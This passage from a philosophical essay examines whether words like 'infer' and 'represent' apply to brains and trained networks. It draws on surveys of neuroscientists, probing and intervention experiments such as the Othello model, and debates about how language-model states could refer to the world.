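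Boghossian would also require that a person who infers take one fact to support a change in what to believe. Someone who reasons "it's foggy, so I should trust my hands more than usual" does this. Their visual system may make the same adjustment without their noticing. Producing the same number doesn't make the two the same kind of process, although a science of perception may have good reason to study what they have in common.

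### Persons, parts and the role of a word in science

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to calling the visual system's adjustment an inference. They argued in a 2003 book on the foundations of neuroscience that the meaning of a word lies in the rules for its use. We say that a person has inferred something because of what they say and do, for example when they give their reasons or answer an objection. A visual system can neither do these things nor fail to do them. On this view, "the visual system inferred the width" is senseless rather than false, because "inferred" makes sense only when applied to the whole person, not to a part. Scientists may introduce a new technical sense, but then they can't keep drawing conclusions that follow only from the old one.

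This complaint applies more directly to "the horse direction infers" than to "the model infers", since the model is not a part of a person or an animal. But Bennett and Hacker also thought that such words apply only to human beings and to creatures that behave enough like them. The classifier clearly doesn't qualify. A language model that gives reasons and answers objections is a harder case for anyone whose criteria concern behaviour, and they would have to say what else the criteria include.

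Dennett replied that nobody should credit parts of the brain with full-blown beliefs. He had himself distinguished explanations of persons from explanations of their parts in 1969. But he thought scientists usefully credit the parts with a reduced kind of belief or inference, without many of the usual implications, to explain how a whole person can think. He also doubted that philosophers can discover the rules of ordinary language by consulting their own sense of what is permissible, because discovering those rules would require studying how people speak.

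Dennett's reply seems right about what scientists may do. It also obliges them to say which of a word's ordinary implications they have dropped, which Bennett and Hacker would welcome. For example, someone who says that a network inferred a block's width might mean that it weighed the evidence by reliability, but not that it believes the result or could defend it.

Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing our grounds for applying a word with what the word refers to. Children learn the word "pain" partly by seeing people wince, but pain isn't wincing. Similarly, even if we recognise inference by what people say, it might be something that goes on in their brains. This is a fair point about criteria, but it doesn't establish Helmholtz's claim that perception involves unconscious inference. Searle himself held elsewhere that a mental state must be of a kind that could become conscious,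 and he rejected the visual system's supposed unconscious inferences because they could not become conscious.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor holds that science can discover that psychological words apply literally to more things than anyone had thought. One of her reasons is that scientists extend mathematical models from people to other creatures. In one model of choosing between two options, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The model fits both human choices and fruit flies' choices between odours. Figdor concludes that we have reason to say that flies decide in the same sense as people, not a metaphorical or weakened one. This would mean that humans no longer set the standard for what counts as deciding.

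By this reasoning, if the formula for combining sight and touch describes both people and a network, the network may literally infer. But the formula also describes the bead. The same equation can describe a swinging pendulum and an electrical circuit, and nobody concludes from this that the circuit swings. Figdor can answer that a shared model justifies extending the word "infer" only when scientists use the model to explain the same ability in both cases. That excludes the bead, but it requires deciding which abilities are the same. Boghossian counts being answerable for one's reasoning as part of the ability to infer, but a vision scientist does not.

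The philosopher Gary Hatfield, like Cummins, wanted philosophers to start from the theories that scientists actually hold. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over whether psychologists may speak of representation, computation and inference usually let the answer depend on how well these notions fit everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Hatfield thought this was a mistake. It is far from clear that experimental psychologists ever adopted the language of beliefs and desires.

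By this standard, "infers" is useful in the theory of sight and touch. It leads researchers to look for two measurements and their reliabilities, and lets them predict how the estimate will change in fog or with experience. In the case of the bead, the word adds nothing to an account of stiffness and force. It doesn't matter whether the visual system takes its premises to support a conclusion, because the theory doesn't assume that it does.

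Hatfield's approach is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a scientist may use a word. But a word that has a role in one theory may not have the same role in another theory or in ordinary conversation. A vision scientist who reads that a language model "inferred" a user's age might expect it to have weighed several pieces of evidence by their reliability. The engineer who wrote the sentence may have meant only that the model produced a number.

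## Whether researchers in different fields mean different things by "representation"

Dennett told Bennett and Hacker that nobody can discover the rules for using a word without studying how people use it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) studied how researchers use "representation". They described experiments to the researchers and asked whether the word applied, rather than asking them to define it.

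The survey was completed by 736 people. Favela and Machery excluded some, such as those who couldn't say what the study had been about, and set aside a small group of cognitive scientists. That left 520 people: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

### Four scenarios and six descriptions

Each participant read about four invented experiments on how the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces, reacts to pictures. After looking at sample recordings, participants rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three imply that the activity has content: it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus. Two, "responds to" and "processes", are causal. The sixth is "carries information about".

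Three scenarios had two versions, and each participant saw one version of each, chosen at random. In the first scenario, the recording came either from a single neuron or from the whole area. In the second, the area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. In the third, all participants learned that the area's activity correlated with faces, and some also learned that the area was connected to a wider network, which was meant to show that the area had a function. The fourth scenario had one version, in which an area that responds to faces responds once to a house, much like the case of the cow at night.

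Favela and Machery wrongly predicted both that scientists would treat the six descriptions alike and that they would be willing to call the response to the house a misrepresentation.

In the first three scenarios, neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers also clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority in every field said yes.

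The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor accounted for. The measure is η², so 0.20 means 20 per cent.

| Scenario | Wording of the description | Participant's field | Version of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or whole area | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.001 or less |
| Faces only, or faces and houses | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Correlation only, or part of a network | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
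| One response to a house | 0.02 | 0.02 | (one version) |

These figures combine all six descriptions. For "represents" alone, whether the area was part of a network made no detectable difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces (p < 0.001), but for neuroscientists the difference was not significant (p = 0.059).

The paper gives the sizes of these last two effects as 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations. These seem too low, because the test statistics printed beside them (t = 5.7 for the psychologists and 1.9 for the neuroscientists) correspond, in groups of this size, to about 0.9 and 0.3. If the larger figures are right, specificity matters a great deal to psychologists and may matter somewhat to neuroscientists too.

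### Small differences between fields

Responses to the same experiment differed little between disciplines. A participant's field accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in the first three scenarios and 2 per cent in the fourth. In the first scenario, the largest gap was 0.14 standard deviations, between philosophers and psychologists. The differences should have been larger if "representation" were a different technical term in each discipline, so this is good evidence against a strong claim that the word's meaning varies by discipline, at least among these three. The main exception is the psychologists' concern with specificity.

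Favela and Machery's result is weaker evidence against the view that "represents" is a hybrid term, because on that view what counts as representing depends on the aims of the research. They described the same kind of experiment to every participant and didn't say what the experimenters wanted to find out. A neuroscientist might require only a correlation when choosing where to record, but much more when explaining an animal's behaviour.

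The sample was also too small to compare specialities within a field. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists and found that their views on the mind and brain varied with academic background and research area. The survey had no question about the word "representation", and only about 1.4 per cent of those invited responded, but the findings are a reason not to treat neuroscientists as a single group.

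In an earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) asked 266 authors in two specialities how they intuitively defined representation, whether it could be measured, and at what scale. About half of them studied place cells. The others used multivariate pattern analysis, which trains a classifier to tell from a brain scan what a person is seeing, much as a probe reads a network's activations. There were 102 replies.

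All but one of these authors described a relation between something in the brain and something else, usually in the outside world. Vilarroya thought most would accept that a neural representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for" some feature of the environment in the workings of the brain. Their agreement is not surprising, because he had chosen only authors whose papers already used the word in roughly this sense. Nearly all accepted that representations can exist at any scale, from single cells to networks, which fits the result of Favela and Machery's first scenario.

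The authors differed over what "standing for" involves. Some said only that the activity points to or designates a feature. Others said that it carries information about the feature, encodes it, or maps or mirrors it. Vilarroya warns against reading a theory into each choice of verb, and the four descriptions are compatible. But Vilarroya observes that "information" usually means different things in the two specialities. In research on place cells, it is a statistical dependence between firing and location, while in pattern analysis it is usually the thing the activity is about, such as a banana. Comparing neuroscientists with psychologists would not reveal a difference like this.

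In a podcast discussion with Favela, Machery, Egan and the philosopher Rosa Cao, the neuroscientist John Krakauer suggested another difference within neuroscience, that whether researchers say "represents" depends on the ability they are studying, even when the measurements are of the same kind (Middlebrooks, 2025, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*). Sensors in the muscles fire in a way that depends on position and speed, but people who study reflexes seldom say that the sensors represent these things. Researchers do say "represents" when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a task that involves thinking. Machery replied that one could check this by counting words in published papers.

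### Reluctance to speak of error

On average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that the brain had made a mistake when the face area responded to a house. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it a mistake. Since a thought or a sentence can be false, the scientists' answers count against the claim that scientists simply apply the everyday notion of aboutness to the brain. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists don't distinguish representations, such as maps, from natural signs, such as smoke.

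Favela and Machery call the concept of representation "confused" and "unclear" in their *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*. "Confused" means that people use one word for two different things, and "unclear" means that they have few commitments about what must be true of a state for it to be a representation, or about what follows if it is one.

Another explanation, from a reader of the précis, is that scientists may know perfectly well what a misrepresentation would be, but want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying that it has made an error. The authors conceded that their data could not rule this out, although they thought the face area's function was well enough known. The ratings give this explanation some support. The wording made little difference in this scenario (η² = 0.02), so participants were reluctant to call the response a mistake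 in any terms, not just to say that it "misrepresents". A single odd response might also just be noise. The result is therefore better evidence that scientists are slow to diagnose errors in the brain than that they have no concept of such errors.

Ben Baker, a philosopher who co-wrote *Use and usability*, read the results differently. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker suggested that scientists are mostly, perhaps only, interested in the causes and effects of brain states. If so, Baker thought, scientists should drop the word "representation" because it is a distraction.

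Egan thinks that neuroscientists have a purely causal or informational notion in mind and use the richer word "represents" as a gloss. Machery objected that scientists who meant only a causal relation should have accepted "represents" as readily as "responds to" in the survey. Krakauer sided with Egan and thought the survey had prompted people to draw a distinction that they ignore in their daily work. A survey can't easily settle that, because any question about the word may have the same effect. A study of how scientists write when nobody is asking them about the word would be a better test.

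Baker hopes that scientists will reform the concept, and proposes a further experiment. The third scenario told participants that the face area was part of a network, but not that the network had done anything for the organism. The new experiment could compare a brain area that has a role in a small process found in only one species with an area that has a role in a large and ancient process. If scientists were more willing to say "represents" in the second case, this would suggest that they care about functions of the kind Millikan describes. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the answers, but agree that the question is empirical.

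Another reason not to conclude much from the third scenario is that a connection to a network shows that other areas *could* use the activity, but not that they do. Someone who requires actual use, as at Level 3 of *Use and usability*, could reasonably have answered "neither agree nor disagree" in both versions.

### What the surveys leave unknown about machine learning

Favela and Machery had planned to include computer scientists, but left them out when recruiting. So we don't know how people who build or study artificial networks would have answered.

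Cao thinks computer scientists use "representation" loosely, for any activation, to describe how information changes from stage to stage rather than to explain a mental ability. If so, machine-learning researchers would probably agree that a layer "represents" faces even if it also responded to houses. But some interpretability researchers also require an effect on the network's output, as the definition of a feature in *Understanding AI from the Inside* does. Use of the word may therefore vary more within machine learning than between the three surveyed fields.

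Inman Harvey, a reader of the précis, suggested that people in AI might find the word unproblematic because programming consists largely of building and manipulating representations. Programmers use the notion to explain other things and rarely feel that it needs explaining. Others think a theory of the mind has to explain representation itself. Both groups would answer yes to "Does cognition involve representations?" without noticing how much they disagree.

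For now, the evidence about machine learning comes mainly from such informed impressions and from close reading of papers, like Williams's work on "feature". Repeating the survey with a layer of an image classifier in place of the face area would add to this evidence and also help to interpret the original results. Because researchers can intervene on a network, the third scenario could describe actual use. In the fourth, participants would know exactly what the network had been trained to do. If they still refused to call its response to a house a mistake, caution about the system's task would be a poor explanation for their refusal.

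### Whether a useful concept has to sort cases

In a 2023 commentary on the survey, Richmond accepts that scientists are unsure which brain activity counts as a representation, but denies that this makes the concept defective. Some researchers think of misinformation as a virus, which lets them borrow models of how diseases spread, although they don't believe it is the same kind of thing as influenza. Engineers likewise model traffic with the equations for fluids. If we asked them whether traffic is a fluid, we would learn nothing about how the concept helps them. In Richmond's wider account, the concept of representation also helps scientists build models. Richmond adds that the survey's participants may have been wary because the questions came from philosophers, who are known to be particular about the word "representation".

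The comparison shows that a concept can be useful without being used to classify cases, but it doesn't fit the survey very well. Misinformation researchers would presumably *disagree* that a false rumour is a virus, because they know they are borrowing a model. The neuroscientists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented a face, and nearly all participants said that cognition really involves representations. Many of them seem to think that the word refers to something real, but aren't sure what.

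*Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops the same criticism and describes how one might test what a concept contributes. It models its test on work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who described a simple system to some people by its mechanism and to others by its function, then asked what had caused what. People given the mechanism seemed to look for something passed along from cause to effect, while people given the function seemed to ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause. The description changed how they reasoned, regardless of which things they would have said have functions.

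A similar experiment on "represents" would be easy to design. Two groups of researchers could read reports of the same data about the horse direction, one using the word "represents" and the other "responds to". The experimenter would ask both groups what they expect the network to do with a plastic horse and which measurement they would make next. The word "represents" would be useful if the group that read it more often planned an intervention, but misleading if that group only became more confident that the network can recognise horses.

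### Reforming, dropping or tolerating the word

In 2023 Favela and Machery presented two remedies for an imprecise concept, explication and elimination, and did not favor either. They gave an example of a problem that imprecision can cause. Brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people use concepts. Some neuroscientists take this as evidence about how the brain represents concepts, while others say the activity is a side effect and not the representation itself. Favela and Machery think more scans are unlikely to settle the matter until the two sides agree on what would make the activity a representation.

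By the time of their précis, they doubted that either remedy would work, because philosophers have little influence on how neuroscientists write and the word is too widespread to remove. They also suggested that the imprecision might be useful. Biologists in different specialities have long used "gene" in somewhat different senses, and a loose shared word may help them learn from each other.

Favela and Machery later came to disagree. In the 2025 discussion, Machery said he had come to value loose concepts because they let ideas move from one area of science to another, even when this causes some confusion. He had also found few cases in which a deliberate reform had lasted. Cao mentioned temperature, a concept that scientists did make precise, but they did it themselves, and Machery noted that it took them hundreds of years. Favela would rather get rid of "representation" altogether. He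 asked why, if the word can mean several things, people don't just name the one they mean. He also worried that when engineers describe networks with mental words such as "hallucinating", the public and funding bodies take them literally.

Krakauer also objected to tolerance, but for the opposite reason. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls it a sad fate for such a deep and important concept. As a stroke neurologist, he has seen patients lose the ability to represent shapes but keep their language, and he thinks the word "representation" should be reserved for such abilities. Using it for any correlation between neurons and a stimulus makes neuroscientists seem close to explaining those abilities when they are not. Cao agreed that this mistake is common and serious, but saw no need to restrict the word if each group keeps its use distinct from the others. Egan thought the word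 is often useful, but agreed that many neuroscientists misuse it. In her view, the worst offenders are philosophers who cite neuroscience as if it had solved the problem of how brain states can be about things.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that scientists cannot yet make the concept of representation precise. Scientists use it to try to explain abilities such as memory and perception, but they don't know whether successful explanations will involve single neurons, networks or something else. A strict definition now might exclude states that turn out to matter. One commenter replied that no number of correlations could show what a state is about, and that waiting for more data therefore won't help.

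Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give an example that bears on this reply. Retinal cells respond to pressure on the eye as well as to light, which is why Helmholtz's finger produced a patch of light. Scientists still say that these cells represent light, not *light or pressure*, because they want to explain vision. Their choice of what to explain excludes pressure, which the correlations alone would not do. Here at least, they use "represents" in a way that treats one of a state's normal causes as irrelevant to its content.

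Favela's question is useful for reporting a result, but less useful as a rule for planning research. A scientist who suspects that later areas use the activity, but has not yet shown it, needs a word for what they are looking for.

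## What experiments on trained networks show about content

Researchers can read, erase or alter any activation in a trained network and then run the network again on the same input. Neuroscientists often have no good way to check whether later brain areas use a signal. If experiments can settle what a state is about without relying on the experimenter's own choices, trained networks are the best place to run them.

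### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions on representation that many philosophers accept and turned each into a test. One of Harding's invented examples concerns BERT, an early language model, which has to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether this is true, we need to know what it would be for the model to represent the word as a verb. For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets these conditions:

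1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. Researchers test this by training a probe on some inputs and checking that it also succeeds on others.
2. **Use:** the network uses that information to do its task. Researchers test this by removing the information, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the output gets worse.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. Researchers test this by taking an input on which the network failed, changing the activations so that they indicate the truth about the property, and seeing whether the output improves.

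We can use a probe's loss to calculate a minimum for how much information the activations carry. Suppose half of the photographs show a horse, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given photograph does. The probe's loss is its average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Measured in bits, the loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If the loss on new photographs is 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

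Use is harder to test, because we know exactly what arithmetic the later layers do but not which probe, if any, handles the information in a similar way. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers. Removing the information must make every plausible stand-in less certain. To count as plausible, a probe might have to be linear, for example, and no bigger than necessary. Nobody can train all the plausible probes, so researchers train several and treat them as a sample. The removal should also leave the answers of probes for other properties nearly unchanged.

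The damage also has to match the information the researchers meant to remove. Suppose a model that has read "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output may be worse, but it still favours the singular verb, so the researchers have disturbed something else.

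To test for misrepresentation in the BERT example, researchers would change the activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. For the photograph of the cow at night, they could lower the horse component until the probes indicated "no horse". If the classifier then output "cow", its original state had misrepresented the cow as a horse.

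As at Level 2 of *Use and usability*, this deals with the disjunction problem only relative to a task, because the task determines what counts as an improvement. Harding stipulates the task, so we can't learn from the experiment whether the task comes from the network's training, as Shea would say, or from the people who use the network.

Even with a fixed task, some properties may be impossible to separate. Harding allows that it may be indeterminate whether a state represents *horse* or *horsey outline* if every change that affects the probes for one affects the probes for the other just as much. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing on inputs that have one property but not the other, such as horses under blankets. They can also choose better methods than the popular one that trains a linear probe, removes the direction it relied on, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds.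 Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with much of this but drops the condition about misrepresentation. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring reliable success, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success, nor does inaccuracy alone explain failure. An animal whose predator detector gives nine false alarms for every real one may live longer than an animal with a more accurate detector. This is a good reason not to equate accuracy with success, but it doesn't show that we can do without the condition, because the alarms can be false only if the detector's states can be wrong.

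### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe is a small learning system, so with enough parameters and examples it might learn to classify words or photographs itself, from raw information that the network has merely passed along. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check for this.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "horse" might always count as a preposition and "runs" as an adjective. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

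| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe did slightly better on the real tags, but it could learn almost any set of tags, so its success is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

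Selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. A probe can look up a word's tag only if the activations identify the word, so the network also contributes to success on random tags.

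*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, says that high selectivity indicates that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the information is present in an accessible form. But high selectivity can't show that later layers use the information. It also can't show whether the network represents *horse* or *horse or cow at night*, because neither label is random and a probe trained on either would easily beat its control.

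### The network that learned Othello

The best-known experiments that go beyond probing use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the kind used for language to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

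Li and colleagues then tried to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong roughly 20 per cent of the time, and nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, less than 2 per cent. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe indicated a different board, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the network computes a stand-in for the board and uses it.

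Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". This was a much simpler form of storage than the failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested. By adding and subtracting the directions the new probes found, the researchers could turn a "yours" into a "mine" and change the predicted moves accordingly.

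Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Suppose a direction scores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Player to move | Disc | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, black and white discs both have an average score of 0. Information about whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because the colour is the *product* of the turn (+1 for black, −1 for white) and the score, and a linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it could recover the colours.

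### A discovery or a better description?

The same vector for "mine" works on every turn, whereas a vector for "black" would have to change sign after each move. This difference is a fact about the network, so Nanda and colleagues did more than rename what Li and colleagues had found, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either label from the other.

On Shea's theory, this result is also a discovery about content. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player who makes it. A disc's colour explains the network's success only when we add whose turn it is, so the state represents *mine*. Egan can accept all the results and still treat both labels as glosses. "Mine" is better for explaining how the network finds legal moves, but a commentator who used the network to follow a match might prefer "black". A pluralist can say that the activations carry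 information about both, and so represent both in the weakest sense, but that only "mine" and "yours" are in a format that a linear probe can read.

The network is also a better candidate than the horse classifier for Ramsey's kind of representation, a model whose parts stand in for the parts of something else. When researchers change the network's state for one square, its predictions of which moves are legal on other squares change as they should for the altered board. This suggests that the network's calculations rely on how its states for the squares are related, as Ramsey's second car relied on the shape of its groove.

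The experiments could distinguish "mine" from "black" because the two labels differ on every other move. It is harder to distinguish *the board* from *the board that the list of moves implies*, because the two are always the same when the list is accurate. If someone recording a real match writes down the wrong square, the later moves will be legal on the players' board but perhaps not on the implied one. Researchers could insert such an error and observe the network's states. A network that revised its states to fit the later moves would be tracking the match, while one that kept to the implied board would be tracking the list. If a network was trained only on accurate lists, learning the difference would not have improved its predictions during training.

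### What later experiments added

Some researchers suspected that the Othello result was partly an artefact of probing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained models from seven families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for the board's layout using a method that didn't need labelled examples. In some cases all the models identified the right positions on a board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The evidence that such networks learn the board's layout therefore doesn't depend on probes trained to find it.

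Other studies examined where in the network the board is located. Li and colleagues had altered several layers in succession. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that altering only one layer also worked, though less well. It compares the activations to scratch paper on which successive layers fill in the board while using what is already there. A researcher might therefore be able to read the board from one layer but need to change several to control it.

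*MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello. To change how a network encoded a square, the researchers multiplied a probe's direction by 5 and added it to the activations at all eight layers. Directions found for the classic game worked about as well in a variant as the variant's own directions, even though the two sets were only moderately similar.

One explanation is that both directions share a part that the network uses, and each also has a part that the network ignores. If the used and ignored parts are equally long and at right angles, and the two ignored parts are unrelated, the directions have a cosine similarity of only ½ (where 1 means identical) but steer the network equally well. Researchers could test this by isolating the shared part. If it accounted for all of the steering effect, it would be a better candidate for the vehicle than either direction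 the probes found.

There may not always be a single best account of what a network's activations represent. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a long list of simpler features. Depending on its settings, an autoencoder can break the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that one of these breakdowns must be the true one. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the correct level, and different breakdowns of a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its output or understanding how it generalises.

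A good intervention should do more than disturb the network. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studied networks trained to solve small cube puzzles of the Rubik's type. It used linear probes to replace the cube's state, as encoded in the network, with that of a different cube. An attempt succeeded only if the network's next move was good for the different cube and not for the original. Over 36,440 attempts, the intervention succeeded more often in networks explicitly trained to keep track of the cube than in those that were not, which suggests that they relied more on the state the probes had found.

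*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a further standard for interventions on networks that predict how a situation will develop. After the intervention, the network should produce the whole intended sequence of events, and the result should differ from what happens when researchers change nothing, make a random change or aim at the wrong target. These comparisons serve roughly the same purpose for interventions as control tasks do for probes.

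### Reading and changing language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines the two methods in the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers copied activations from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it had to answer directly, and recorded which copies corrected the answer. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether a copy would succeed.

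Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting how early a state came. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes after shuffling the labels among states from the same position. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked successful states above unsuccessful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

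These probes detect a property defined by an intervention, so the study connects information with causal effect more closely than most. But "would rescue the answer" describes a state's effect and leaves its content open. The state might be about an intermediate result, the final answer or the kind of problem, and the figures are consistent with all three.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to naming what states are about. The researchers trained vectors that, when added to the input, prompt a model to name the entity linked to a given activation. They applied this method to the model Phi-2's activations for the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The activations for "Lights" yielded "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26, and the activation for "landmark" yielded "Eiffel Tower" at layer 32.

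The word "Paris" doesn't appear in the phrase, so the state can't be about that string of letters in the input. The state might be about the city, or only about a group of expressions that people use in similar ways.

### Whether a state linked to "Paris" is about the city

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, and nothing connects them to the world. Harnad thought the symbols in a computer were in the same position, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but they too receive only text during their initial training. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors could refer to things in the world without depending on people to interpret them.

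In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It may send "coconut" at the right moments, but it has never come across a coconut, so its messages may seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

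Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this conclusion. They first distinguish several things that people call grounding, such as linking a word to other words, to images or to a database. These links only connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how any representation refers to the world. Even a network that learned to predict a complete recording of everything a person saw, heard and did would receive only the recording. For the same reason, they don't think adding a camera or a robot body to a language model is enough to give it reference.

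They think that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system succeed. A state linked to "Paris" can carry information about the city because people who lived in, visited or read about Paris wrote much of the training text about it. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

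The state meets the second condition only if it has a suitable history. After learning to predict text, most language models undergo preference tuning, in which developers train them to give answers that people prefer, partly because the answers are accurate. If a state persists through this training because it helps the model give true answers about Paris, it has the function of carrying information about Paris.

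The paper also argues, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some limited areas. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network can be more efficient if it tracks the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. Othello is the main example. The paper holds that the network's states are correct or incorrect depending on the actual game and not merely on patterns in the text, although the two always agree when the list of moves has no misprints.

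### Objections from how models are trained

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that preference tuning, a relatively marginal part of training, should determine whether there is meaning, since it isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning doesn't depend on being impressive. A simple animal may have meaningful inner states although it does nothing impressive. This answers Grindrod's objection, but it doesn't show that preference tuning selects for the right thing.

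Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that selection during training doesn't give a language model's representations content of their own. On this view, theories that base content on selection are plausible for animals because selection shaped them directly, through activities like feeding and fleeing. Language models were selected for producing acceptable language, so their connection to the world comes from the people who rated their answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may depend on other people for its origin and still have content of its own, as a non-expert's thought about uranium does.

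That reply seems right about origins, but the raters also decided what counted as success. If they all believed the same falsehood about Paris, training would have rewarded the model for repeating it. The same problem arose with labellers who couldn't tell a plastic horse from a real one. By the causal reasoning that Shea applied to the frog, such training would favour the content *what the raters accept about Paris* over *Paris as it is*. The case that the model represents the city itself is stronger where raters check answers against good evidence. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training links images, language and movement to whether an action succeeds. A state that helps such a robot grasp a cup is more directly connected to cups than most of a chatbot's states are to Paris.

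*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) raises a different objection, that the statistics of words don't determine their meanings. Two speakers could use the same words equally often and in the same combinations but associate them with different concepts. A model that learned only these statistics would be the same whichever speaker had supplied them. This is a serious problem for the view that the statistics alone give the model's states their content, but less of one for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think content also depends on where the text came from. On their account, if one speaker had been describing Paris and the other an imaginary city, identical models trained on their words could have states with different contents.

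They accept a similar consequence. On their account, as on Millikan's, a model that got a trained model's weights by accident would represent nothing, even though every probe and intervention would give the same result in both models. If they are right, no experiment on a finished network could by itself show what its states are about, and researchers would also need to know how it was trained.

### Rival answers

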